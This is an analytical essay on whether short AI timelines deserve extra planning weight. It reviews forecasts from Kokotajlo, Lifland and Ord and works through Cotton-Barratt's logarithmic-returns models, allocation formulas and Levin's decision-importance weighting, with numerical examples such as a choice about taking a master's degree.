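# Whether short AI timelines should dominate decisions because the world is least prepared for them

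## The argument, its premises and the forecasts it rests on

Researchers disagree about when artificial intelligence (AI) will transform the world. Some expect it in 2027 or 2028, others in the late 2030s or the 2040s, and the available evidence doesn't settle the question. Governments, charities and people choosing a career still have to plan. One common argument is that they should plan above all for early arrival, because the world would then have had the least time to prepare. The argument depends on forecasts of when AI will reach certain abilities, and on judgements about how much good extra effort would do in each case. People who share the forecasts often disagree about those judgements.

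### Timelines as distributions

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. A careful forecaster thinks of it as a probability distribution, with some chance of arrival next year, perhaps a larger chance the year after, and then a chance that shrinks over decades without reaching zero. Newspapers tend to quote only one year. The mode of the distribution is the single most likely year, and the median is the date by which arrival is as likely as not. The 80% interval covers the dates between the earliest tenth and the latest tenth of the probability.

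The median date in an AI timeline forecast is later than the mode, or most likely date, because a future milestone cannot arrive earlier than today but can arrive very late. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher well known for expecting AI soon, published a forecast for AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. As of early 2026, his most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Grouped by American presidential term, his probabilities were 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. Preparing only for the most likely term would therefore ignore almost two thirds of the probability.

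Confusing the mode with the median has already distorted public debate. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail how superhuman AI might arrive, and set the decisive events in the year they then thought most likely. Their medians were later, as they explained in a note added that November. When the group released a new forecasting model, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new model's central output and reported that the forecasters had pushed back their date. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a correction of the press reports by his research group, the AI Futures Project.

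### Why the milestone matters

Forecasters' dates can be compared only if they refer to the same event. The AI Futures Project uses a series of increasingly advanced milestones. An "automated coder" exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists once such a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This is one way to mark the full automation of AI research, when AI systems can do all the work of developing AI without people. Kokotajlo's distribution concerned a more advanced milestone, AI that equals or outperforms top experts in all areas.

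Forecasters disagree about how much time will separate these milestones. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median dates for the automated coder and for AI at the level of top experts were about a year apart, while his colleague Eli Lifland's were about three years apart.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has long worked on AI forecasts, asks on her blog Planned Obsolescence how quickly the world outside the AI companies would change if AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in 2028. On one view, AI improving AI leads within months to systems vastly more capable than people, which then need only months, weeks or days to create technologies that would have taken humans centuries. On a slower view, AI must first automate the physical side of its own production, including chips and factories, and the world becomes unrecognisable over several years. Many sceptics expect science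 to go modestly faster or to keep its present pace. Cotra suspects that, among people who say AGI (artificial general intelligence, loosely AI with the full range of human abilities) is close, much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk is about this period of rapid improvement, known as takeoff.

The useful milestone for planners is the point after which preparation no longer helps. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes the arrival of a capability from its physical effects, from a visible takeover by AI, and from the "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the course of events. None of these is easy to observe, and most writers on planning settle for the arrival of transformative AI. This is AI that could change civilisation, for example because it could double the pace of scientific progress, or could take over if it were misaligned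 (pursuing goals its makers did not intend). The definition is somewhat vague, but with a more precise one, such as the automation of 99% of remote jobs, planners would also have to forecast how that date relates to the deadline for being ready.

### The forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project has kept an unusually full record of how its forecasts have changed. The table shows median forecasts for when AI will reach the level of top experts. The April 2026 figures apply the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced that month.

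| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The forecast dates moved later through 2025, as events ran somewhat behind the published scenario and the group corrected and then replaced its model. In spring 2026 they moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this to faster progress in coding agents. It relies chiefly on the "time horizon", the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from five and a half months to four. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based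 on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers, and its dates were only slightly earlier.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

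The update's forecasters all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave the superhuman researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029. Their simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Among the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate, the median date is in February 2027. It is later if the runs must also match the smaller speed-up they estimate for May 2026. According to *What mattered · week 47* (2026), from the newsletter Way Into AI, the group's chart places every forecaster's date for AI that beats top experts between September 2027 and September 2028.

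Others also revised their forecasts. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported that experts say superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, may arrive as soon as 2027. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates by naive extrapolation that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds.

METR had unusual access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outside readers cannot check METR's judgement for themselves. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research and leave open whether automated researchers would soon produce AI that beats experts in every other field, where data may be slow to collect. The findings do leave this open, and people with long timelines have always doubted that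 one would quickly lead to the other.

Tadepalli also doubts the size of AI's contribution. Anthropic may simply have expanded the computing power it uses for experiments. In one published model, doubling this relative to trend would yield 1.24 times the usual progress with no extra help from AI. Anthropic staff reported in informal polls that AI made their work up to 12 times faster, while a survey at OpenAI implies a figure nearer 1.3. However, the OpenAI question compared the newest models with an older one, GPT-5.2, rather than with having no AI, so the contrast is smaller than it looks.

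Mowshowitz falls in between, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The recent record gives little support for dismissing the early dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the general public and AI experts had all expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and then only slightly.

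Longer forecasts have not been ruled out, though the best-known ones predate the November revisions. In March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead and about a one-in-five chance of arrival within five years. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, put his median for the full automation of remote work at 2045.

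The AI Futures Project's November dates also assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development, though Lifland and colleagues are themselves calling for a pause. A planner needs the probability that AI will in fact arrive early, which is lower to the extent that companies or governments might hold it back.

### The argument step by step

In the early scenario the milestone comes soon, and in the late scenario it comes after that. Writers set the cutoff at different points, such as the end of 2027, the end of a presidential term or five years from now.

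1. The sooner transformative AI arrives, the less prepared society will be.
2. Less preparation means more danger.
3. Extra effort therefore does more good in the early scenario than in the late one.
4. So the early scenario deserves more weight in planning than its probability alone would give it.
5. The extra weight is large enough to decide the plan.

The claim that the world will be less prepared if AI comes sooner assumes that people would use additional years to prepare. The claim that poor preparation is dangerous also needs evidence, about what governments and companies have and have not done. The "therefore" in the middle of the list needs more care, because the most dangerous situation is not always the one where effort removes the most danger. An hour of a doctor's time may do far more for a patient with a curable infection than for one who is beyond treatment, even though the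 second patient is in greater danger. The final step is a claim about size, and none of the earlier steps supplies a number. Someone can accept that the early scenario deserves extra weight and still deny that it should settle what to do.

People use the word "dominate" for conclusions of very different strength, which causes much confusion. The mildest is a tilt, which gives the early scenario a share of attention somewhat larger than its probability, as Ord recommends to governments. A stronger conclusion gives it most of the weight, so that the typical researcher or grant should aim at early arrival while a minority of the work serves later dates. The strongest treats early arrival as certain and judges every project by whether it produces results in time. Evidence for a tilt does not establish either of the stronger conclusions. Mowshowitz, who takes arrival in 2027 very seriously, rejects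 plans that presume more time than that, and also plans that stake everything on 2027 with no fallback if events take longer.

### Probability times leverage

These conclusions can be compared by giving each scenario a priority equal to its probability multiplied by its leverage. Leverage is how much a given amount of effort improves the outcome if that scenario happens. The priority is then the expected benefit of a unit of effort aimed at the scenario, assuming for simplicity that work aimed at one scenario is useless in the other.

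We can use Ord's one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years and assume that a unit of effort in the late scenario does one unit of good.

- With equal leverage, the early scenario scores 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the late one 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The early scenario's share of the total is 20%, exactly its probability.
- If effort does three times as much good in the early scenario, it scores 0.6 against 0.8. Its share rises to 43%, which is a marked tilt but less than half.
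- If effort does six times as much good there, it scores 1.2 against 0.8 and takes 60%, most of the weight.

No finite multiple brings the share to 100%. Acting as if early arrival were certain would be justified only if effort aimed at the late scenario were worth nothing now, perhaps because others could do the same work just as well later.

A scenario's share of the total may differ from the share of the budget it should get. If each unit of effort did as much good as the one before it, a funder should put everything into whichever scenario scored higher, however narrow the margin. In practice, leverage falls as the best projects are funded, so a large funder should spread its spending until the two products are equal. If benefits grow with the logarithm of spending, the ideal split matches the percentages above. One person's work is too little to change leverage much, so an individual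 may reasonably work only on the scenario that currently scores higher, even where a whole community should divide its effort.

Under this rule, the early scenario takes more than half the weight when its leverage, relative to the late scenario's, exceeds the odds against early arrival, (1 − *p*) / *p*, where *p* is its probability. At Ord's 20%, effort must do more than four times as much good in the early scenario as in the late one. At the 28% that Kokotajlo gave in early 2026 for arrival during the current presidential term, the threshold is about 2.6. At the 35–65% that Lifland and colleagues now give for arrival before 2028, it falls from about 1.9 to 0.5, so at the top of their range the early scenario would outweigh the late one even if effort did only a little more than half as much good there. Someone who accepts the November forecasts can therefore reach the conclusion almost from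 probability alone, while someone nearer to Ord's view needs the claim about unpreparedness to justify a fourfold difference in leverage.

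## The view that neglect gives early scenarios more weight than their probability

The argument that the early arrival of advanced AI deserves more effort than its probability warrants began as a reply to a case for waiting. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord considered when to do different kinds of work to reduce existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy humanity or ruin its long-term future. He concluded that research on specific dangers should mostly be done in later decades.

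His reason was that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help against it. He called this nearsightedness. Ord imagined someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may then find that AI was not the most serious danger, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. If she had waited, she would have known better what to work on. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

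Other work is worth more if it comes early. Ord's examples were course setting (finding out that a movement is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it), self-improvement, such as a degree or a better-run organisation, and growth. He thought an early hour spent persuading others to join could very well produce a hundred hours of work later, although growth levels off once the most easily interested people have joined. Money and political influence keep their value because people can decide later how to use them. Ord thought that spending labour on growth or course setting straight away might have a tenfold advantage.

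Ord was least sure about serial depth. Some research has to be done in order, like building a skyscraper one storey at a time, so adding people at the end cannot make up for a late start. The examples he knew from business suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

Ord's schedule depended on a forecast from a survey of 174 experts by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading AI researchers in the group, which left 25 to 35 years. Ord proposed spending the first decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth. He allowed for some early technical research, but chiefly because it would show whether the risk was credible, win academic respect and attract recruits.

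### Who can work on an early deadline

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the same institute, accepted most of this but objected to treating the date as known. If AI arrives in 2060, people in the 2030s, 2040s and 2050s can all work on making it safe, but if it arrives in 2025, only people working in the preceding ten years can. Specific research postponed until the 2030s would therefore never be done in time if AI arrives early. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) concluded that people alive now have a special responsibility for early risks, since their work would make up a much larger share of all the work done on those risks.

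He defined "soon" as within twenty years, which from 2015 meant by 2035, and "later" as the five decades after that. He wrote that almost everyone thought later arrival was much more likely. He asked whether the shortage of effort in the early scenario could outweigh its lower probability.

Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people would avoid working on the early scenario to protect their reputations. Suppose someone rightly gives early arrival a 1% chance and works on that scenario for twenty years. In most of the other 99% of cases, the chance will look close to zero in hindsight and the work will look wasted. Few people want to take that risk with their careers, so the early scenario may get less effort than its probability alone would justify.

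The same reasoning applies to the speed of takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued in August 2014 that safety research should generally concentrate on fast takeoff, because much less total safety work would happen in that case.

### Logarithmic returns

A shortage of effort raises leverage only if effort has diminishing returns, and the size of the increase depends on how fast they diminish. Cotton-Barratt proposed a rate in a 2014 essay on problems of unknown difficulty. He assumed that society solves a problem once total effort reaches some threshold, and gains nothing before then. Planners can estimate the threshold fairly well for a task such as giving every child a laptop, but for nuclear fusion or an unproved mathematical conjecture they may not know it even to within a factor of ten.

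Someone that ignorant can treat every doubling within a plausible range as equally likely to contain the threshold. If the lowest plausible difficulty is *a* and the highest is *b*, the chance that a total effort of *x* is enough is

*P*(*x*) = ln(*x*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*).

Suppose the problem could take anything from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years. Raising the total from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success, and so does raising it from 10,000 to 20,000. The second doubling costs ten times as much. The value of one extra unit is the slope of the curve,

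1 / (*x* ln(*b*/*a*)),

so it is proportional to 1/*x*. A single researcher-year adds about 0.011 percentage points when the total is 1,000, and a tenth of that when the total is 10,000.

In this formula, *x* is all the effort the problem will have received by the deadline, including work others have yet to do, so the future size of the field affects the value of work done today.

The range from *a* to *b* matters for whether to work on the problem. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* applies the same model to people who believe that the world will fall just short of solving a problem and that one more push would succeed. If their uncertainty about the difficulty spans several orders of magnitude, they should expect their push to make only a small difference, though this may still justify the effort. But in a comparison between early and late scenarios, most of the range's effect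 cancels out. Cotton-Barratt calculated that even if the uncertainty covered six orders of magnitude in one scenario and three in the other, the comparison would change by only a factor of two.

### The model of direct work

With these returns, the value of an extra unit of work on early arrival (S, for soon), relative to one on late arrival (L), is the product of three ratios:

*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S).

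Here *p* is the probability of the scenario and *r* is the total effort it will receive if it happens. The ratio of efforts is inverted because more effort makes each unit worth less. The remaining term, *n*, is Cotton-Barratt's allowance for nearsightedness, and measures how relevant present work will turn out to be. It favours the early scenario because people have a better idea of what AI will look like then and who will build it.

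He asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute for numbers. They gave the probabilities after a discussion and the rest without one.

| Quantity | Number of estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon ÷ later | 8 | 0.17–1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, soon ÷ later | 5 | 0.5–3 | 1.5 |
| Total effort, later ÷ soon | 5 | 1.4–30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, later ÷ soon | 5 | 1–10 | 3 |

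The medians give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of effort is expected to do about three times as much direct good if it goes to the early scenario rather than the late one. The probability ratio of 0.22 means an 18% chance of early arrival, assuming AI arrives in one of the two periods. At those odds, early work needs about 4.5 times the leverage of late work to do equal good, and the medians put it at 15 times.

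The sample is very small and comes from a single institute, and the answers varied widely. Estimates of total effort ranged from 1.4 to 30. With the other medians unchanged, the low figure would reduce the result to 0.46, which favours later work, and the high figure would raise it to 9.9. The result ranges from about 0.12 with all the least favourable estimates to 153 with all the most favourable ones. Cotton-Barratt himself observed that using a different person's estimates might reverse the conclusion. It is easier to argue about the break-even point, since at the other medians early work comes out ahead if the late scenario will receive more than about three times as much effort in total.

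### When work breeds more work

The model of direct work assumes that nothing done today affects how much other people do later. That assumption excludes Ord's strongest reasons for early growth, so Cotton-Barratt built another model at the opposite extreme. In it, total work on each problem grows exponentially, in proportion to the work already done. If someone adds 1% to the work done so far, the total stays 1% higher until the deadline than it would otherwise have been.

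With logarithmic returns, a total that is 1% higher adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the deadline is near or far. What matters is how much work it takes to add 1%, and this depends on the work done so far. The ratio becomes

*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *h*(L)/*h*(S),

where *h* is past work on each problem. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues thought that the later problem had received about three times as much, so the medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. Work on late arrival is then about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival.

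In this version, neglect still favours the early scenario, but only by a factor of three, which is too little to overcome odds of more than four to one against it. Cotton-Barratt intended both models to be extreme and expected the truth to lie between them. Fields do grow partly because of the work already in them, but this version favours later work by assuming that they grow exponentially for seventy years, which they don't.

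He thought that work on the two scenarios was of similar value, in the sense that neither was better by several orders of magnitude, and that an unusually good project for one would often be better than a typical project for the other. He also concluded that work for late arrival should aim mainly at attracting attention and further work, much as Ord had proposed. The models "weakly suggest" more attention to early arrival, which supports only a modest shift toward it.

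### How much present effort the early scenario should get

Both models compare one extra unit of work on each scenario. A funder or research community also has to decide how to divide all its resources. The small model below is this report's own illustration, not Cotton-Barratt's.

Let *p* be the probability of early arrival. Take the effort available before the early deadline as one unit, and give a share *s* of it to the early scenario. If the early deadline passes without AI, a further *k* units become available, all for the late scenario. Work on one scenario is useless for the other, neither has received any work yet, and returns are logarithmic. The planner then chooses *s* to maximise

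*p* ln(*s*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *s* + *k*).

At the best split, an extra unit is worth the same on both sides, so *p*/*s* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *s* + *k*). Solving for *s* gives

*s* = *p*(1 + *k*), up to a maximum of 100%.

The two periods together have 1 + *k* units of effort, and the early scenario gets a share equal to its probability. All of that share has to come from the present period, because by the next one it will be too late. With a 20% chance of early arrival and as much effort available later as now (*k* = 1), the early scenario should get 40% of present effort. If three times as much becomes available later (*k* = 3), it should get 80%, and if *k* is 4 or more, it should get all of it.

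A thought experiment published in 2023 has the same structure. A planner has 500 people, and nobody else will ever work on the problem. AI will arrive in ten years or in twenty, with equal probability. If the planner splits people evenly between the two deadlines for the first decade and AI doesn't arrive, all 500 will spend the second decade on the later deadline. That deadline would then receive 7,500 person-years in total, against 2,500 for the equally likely early one. To give each deadline 5,000, the planner must put everyone on the early one for the first ten years. The formula gives the same allocation, since 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 100%.

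So a planner may spend all of today's effort on early arrival without believing that it is more likely than not. In the model, the planner works on the early scenario first and still gives the late scenario its share of the total effort afterwards.

### What happens when the assumptions change

The simple formula is sensitive to its assumptions. The table shows the best share of present effort to spend on an early scenario with a 20% probability when one assumption changes at a time.

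| Assumption | Later effort equal to present effort (*k* = 1) | Three times present effort (*k* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic illustration | 40% | 80% |
| Half of early-scenario work also helps in the late scenario | 80% | 100% |
| Present work for the late scenario triples in value through growth | 27% | 40% |
| Present work for the late scenario grows tenfold | 22% | 26% |
| Present work for the late scenario keeps a tenth of its value | 100% | 100% |
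| Past work equal to one unit already serves both scenarios | 0% | 20% |
| Square-root returns | 12% | 24% |

Ord's two guesses have opposite effects here. If a unit spent now on the late scenario becomes *g* units by the time it is needed, the formula changes to *s* = *p*(1 + *k*/*g*). Specific research with a tenth of its later value has a *g* of 0.1, and a planner who can do only such research for the late scenario should leave that scenario entirely to later people. Growth and course setting might have a *g* of 10. If they are available, the early scenario should get little more than its probability. Ord and Cotton-Barratt are therefore largely compatible. The present generation should do specific research mostly for early arrival and build up resources for late arrival, with the balance depending on how well growth works.

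The expected growth of the field doesn't settle that balance. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety, at 10–25% a year. At 15% a year, the effort available in a second decade would be about four times that in the first, enough for the basic formula to assign everything to early arrival. But if a unit invested today also grows fourfold, *k*/*g* is back to 1 and the share is 40%, as if nothing had grown. Expected growth therefore strengthens the case for early work only if the field will grow faster than what a person invests in growing it. This could happen if governments began responding to the danger on their own. How quickly a funder should spend also depends on investment returns and prices.

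Carry-over from early work to later scenarios strengthens the case for early work. Researchers who hurry to meet an early deadline can keep working after it passes, and some of what they have learned will still apply. If a fraction *t* of early work is also useful late, the best share for early work rises to *p*(1 + *k*)/(1 − *t*). The case is weaker if late work is also useful early, and if all work were equally useful in both scenarios, there would be no need to divide effort between them.

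Existing work greatly reduces the share of resources that should go to the early scenario. The basic illustration starts from nothing, so the first units given to that scenario are extremely valuable. If *A* units of past work serve both scenarios and *p* is below one half, the best share falls to *p*(1 + *k*) − *A*(1 − 2*p*). With one unit of past work and *k* = 1, this is below zero, so the planner should spend nothing more on the early scenario. The low number of people working today is therefore weak evidence of neglect by itself. Planners also need to know how much of the existing research would be usable if AI came tomorrow.

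### How fast returns really diminish

These results depend more on the choice of a logarithm than on any other assumption, and Cotton-Barratt warned that a different rate could change the conclusions substantially. In another essay, Cotton-Barratt looked for evidence of a logarithmic law across whole fields of work. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries accumulate at a steady pace while resources grow exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. Approvals of new drugs in the United States have followed a similar pattern.

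Returns to effort may diminish more slowly in young fields. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found a logarithmic relation between the number of first-rate contributors and the number of all contributors in mature fields, and a square-root relation in new ones. Under square-root returns, quadrupling the effort doubles the result, and the value of an extra unit of work falls much more slowly as others join in. The tenfold difference in total effort in the model of direct work would then raise leverage only by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, and the result would fall from 3.3 to 1.04, practically a tie. In the illustration, a scenario with a 20% probability would get only 12% of present effort at *k* = 1.

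AI safety was a new field in 2015, and parts of it still are. But Cotton-Barratt doubted that the number of prominent contributors is a good measure of progress, and the output of a whole field also differs from the chance of solving one problem by a deadline. The square-root finding is a good reason to distrust precise multipliers, but it isn't strong enough to justify confidently replacing the logarithm.

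Returns could also diminish faster. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* describes one such case, in which lines of inquiry differ in promise by many orders of magnitude. Total progress then has a ceiling, but it grows roughly logarithmically over a wide range of effort. If the value of an extra unit fell with the square of total effort, Cotton-Barratt's medians would give 33 instead of 3.3.

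The model fails completely if success requires a minimum amount of work that can't be done in the early scenario. One of Cotton-Barratt's examples is a problem that includes a long, predictable task. If that task takes 1,000 units of work and only 500 will be available in time, adding a 501st achieves nothing, however scarce effort is.

### How much effort will come later

Nobody knows *k* either, and the money available for AI safety could change quickly. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that the next $40 billion a year for Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder of AI safety, depended on two stock-market listings. Anthropic has since gone public. For comparison, Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that Coefficient Giving supports, runs on a grant of $36 million. Even if only a small part of the new money went to AI safety, later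 effort could be many times present effort, unless the field ran out of good projects and people to do them.

The money could also fail to arrive. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person consulted for the piece passed on an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that several of the main safety funders have much of their wealth tied up in AI. Such a crash would probably also slow AI development, so money might be scarcest if AI comes late. Effort could be scarce in that case too. An answer to *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, a question Kokotajlo posted in 2020, suggested that very late AI may follow an "AI winter" in which people have lost interest in AI and come to see safety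 researchers as discredited doomsayers.

A planner can't handle this uncertainty by averaging *k*. Suppose that later effort is equally likely to be three times present effort or half of it. The average is 1.75, and the formula then gives a share of 55%. The best share is about 42%, because extra work for the late scenario would be most valuable if later funders failed to appear. Cotton-Barratt made the same point about his own ratio and noted that the right quantity to average is one over the total effort.

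### What "soon" has come to mean

Cotton-Barratt's early period ends in 2035, so it has about nine years left. The latest medians from Kokotajlo and Lifland fall well inside it, and Ord's is only a few years outside. If AI were equally likely to arrive before or after 2035, the other 2015 estimates would give 15 in the model of direct work and 3 in the growth model, so both would favour early work. But those estimates described a tiny field that expected to have decades, and there is little reason to think they still hold.

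People who now speak of early arrival usually mean a much nearer date. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody intervenes to slow development. Jurkovic thinks most nontechnical people in AI safety are pursuing plans that are unlikely to produce results within the next six to twelve months. If that is right, the early scenario is neglected even by the people most worried about it.

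In so short a period, the work anyone can still do before the deadline is small compared with past and later work. Suppose the field can do one unit of work in the coming year, five units of past work already serve both scenarios, and twenty more units will follow if AI doesn't arrive. At a 20% probability, the formula with past work gives 0.2 × 21 − 5 × 0.6 = 1.2, so the whole year's effort should go to the early scenario. If only ten more units will follow, it gives 0.2 × 11 − 5 × 0.6 = −0.8, so none of the year's effort should go to that scenario.

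## The view that most people should work on the early scenario now

Neglect is only one reason people give for working on the early scenario. Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, gave three more in March 2026, in reply to an essay in which Ord urged people to plan for a wide range of dates. Greenblatt agreed that forecasts should be wide, but he still thought that most people should focus on early arrival, or at least that most of the available labour should, counting better workers for more.

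### Greenblatt's reasons

Greenblatt thinks early scenarios are more neglected. Levin (2026) explains why in *Timelines to what?*, an essay on Coefficient Giving's blog. If AI takes longer, world leaders and many others will probably turn their attention to the problem, and existing projects will have had time to produce results.

Early scenarios are also easier to plan for, because less will have changed. Someone preparing for AI in 2028, unlike someone preparing for 2045, can make good guesses about which companies will build it, in which countries, with what techniques and under which political leaders. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues put this advantage at only 1.5 in 2015, but their early period was twenty years long. The advantage should be larger when the early scenario is two or three years away.

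Greenblatt also expects early arrival to be more dangerous, and thinks most kinds of work achieve more where the danger is greater. He notes that this depends on the overall level of risk and on which kinds of work are best.

His remaining reason is psychological. He expects planning for the next few years to protect people from some biases, because they can think in what he calls "near mode", about concrete things close at hand. He offers no evidence for this, and a tight deadline can also make people think badly, so this reason deserves little weight compared with the others.

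If AGI is very close, work done now may come too late to matter. When Jurkovic advised people in late 2024 to plan for AGI within about three years, a reader asked whether the outcome would already be settled in that case. Jurkovic conceded that a near date possibly makes the problem harder to influence, but said it also makes it more neglected. Nobody has measured either effect, so how much difference people can make remains a matter of judgement.

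### The probabilities behind the view

Greenblatt's conclusion depends on his probabilities as much as on these reasons. He gave the full automation of AI research a 25% chance of happening within two and a half years (by September 2028) and a 50% chance within five (by March 2031). If the early scenario ends in September 2028, effort must do more than three times as much good in it as in the later scenario for the early one to outweigh the later one. If it ends in March 2031, the two scenarios are equally likely and any advantage in leverage is enough. Under Ord's forecast, which is for a somewhat different milestone, the factor must be more than four over the same five years.

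Greenblatt considered deferring to experts who expect AI later. He found that deferring widened his distribution a little and moved its median later, but also raised his probability of very early arrival, so it changed little in practice. He admitted that experts hadn't reached a consensus and that the arguments for his dates weren't clear-cut.

Greenblatt had also changed his mind only recently. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* sets out his reasons (SWE means software engineering). He had watched AI systems carry out software projects that would take people months or years, when the systems could easily check their own results. He raised his probability that AI research would be automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. He gave perhaps 26% for a stricter definition, under which a company that dismissed all its human researchers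 would slow down by only about 5%. He called these guesses unstable, and in the week before publishing he had moved somewhat towards later dates.

If effort does three times as much good in the early scenario, raising that scenario's probability from 15% to 30% raises its share of the weight from 35% to 56%. Someone could therefore have adopted this view within a few months without changing their mind about leverage.

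### When the important decisions come

Most forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, but Levin thinks planners should ask when people will make the decisions that most influence AI's effect on the future. People have probably made some of these decisions already. They will make others shortly before or after AI becomes able to wipe out humanity, and if humanity survives, it will still have to decide how to use AI's capabilities. A plan that produces results a year after some milestone may therefore still be in time to affect some of these decisions.

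In a conversation with Levin, Greenblatt endorsed a rough distribution for these decisions that put 15% of their importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. This distribution is later than his forecast for AI's abilities, which gave about a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated before 2029.

Levin then multiplies each period's importance by the leverage a person's work has in it. He uses a multiplier of 3 for the years before 2029, 1 for the middle two periods, and one third for the years after 2036. The products add up to 103.3, so he divides each by this total to get percentages again. He calls the result the DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage".

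| Period | Decision importance | Multiplier | Product | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The years before 2029 go from the smallest share to the largest, and the years after 2036 do the reverse.

### Whether to take a master's degree

Levin gives the example of a person deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy or go straight into an entry-level policy job. The degree would last from January 2027 to December 2028 and make the person 40% more effective in each year from 2029 through 2036. After that, the rest of their career would matter more and the degree would make no further difference.

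Suppose the person treats the end of 2033 as a deadline. Starting work in 2027 gives seven years of ordinary work. Taking the degree leaves five years, each worth 1.4 ordinary years, for the same total of seven. When Levin replaces the deadline with a distribution of dates for transformative AI, the degree comes out slightly ahead.

If we weight each period by decision importance, getting the degree scores higher than starting work immediately. The person who starts immediately works through all three periods up to 2036 and scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. The graduate loses 15 points by missing the first period but gains 18 by being 1.4 times as effective in the next two, and scores (25 + 20) × 1.4 = 63. The years after 2036 count equally for both, so we can leave them out.

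With the leverage weighting, the years before 2029 count three times as much, so the person loses 45 points by studying for those two years. The gain from the degree is still 18 points, so the job now scores 90 and the degree 63. The degree would have to double the person's effectiveness to make up for the lost time.

Some of Levin's simplifications favour taking the job over the degree. He assumes that a newcomer has as much influence in 2027 as the same person would have in 2036. Most people become more influential with experience, which would make the first two years less valuable. But someone who skips the degree also gains two more years of experience.

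He also applies the multiplier of 3 to worlds in which AI arrives before 2029, but the 15% covers decisions made before 2029, which could include a law passed in 2028 that turns out to matter most in 2040. Such a law deserves some extra weight if few people are working on it now, but it isn't part of an early scenario and may not share that scenario's particular dangers.

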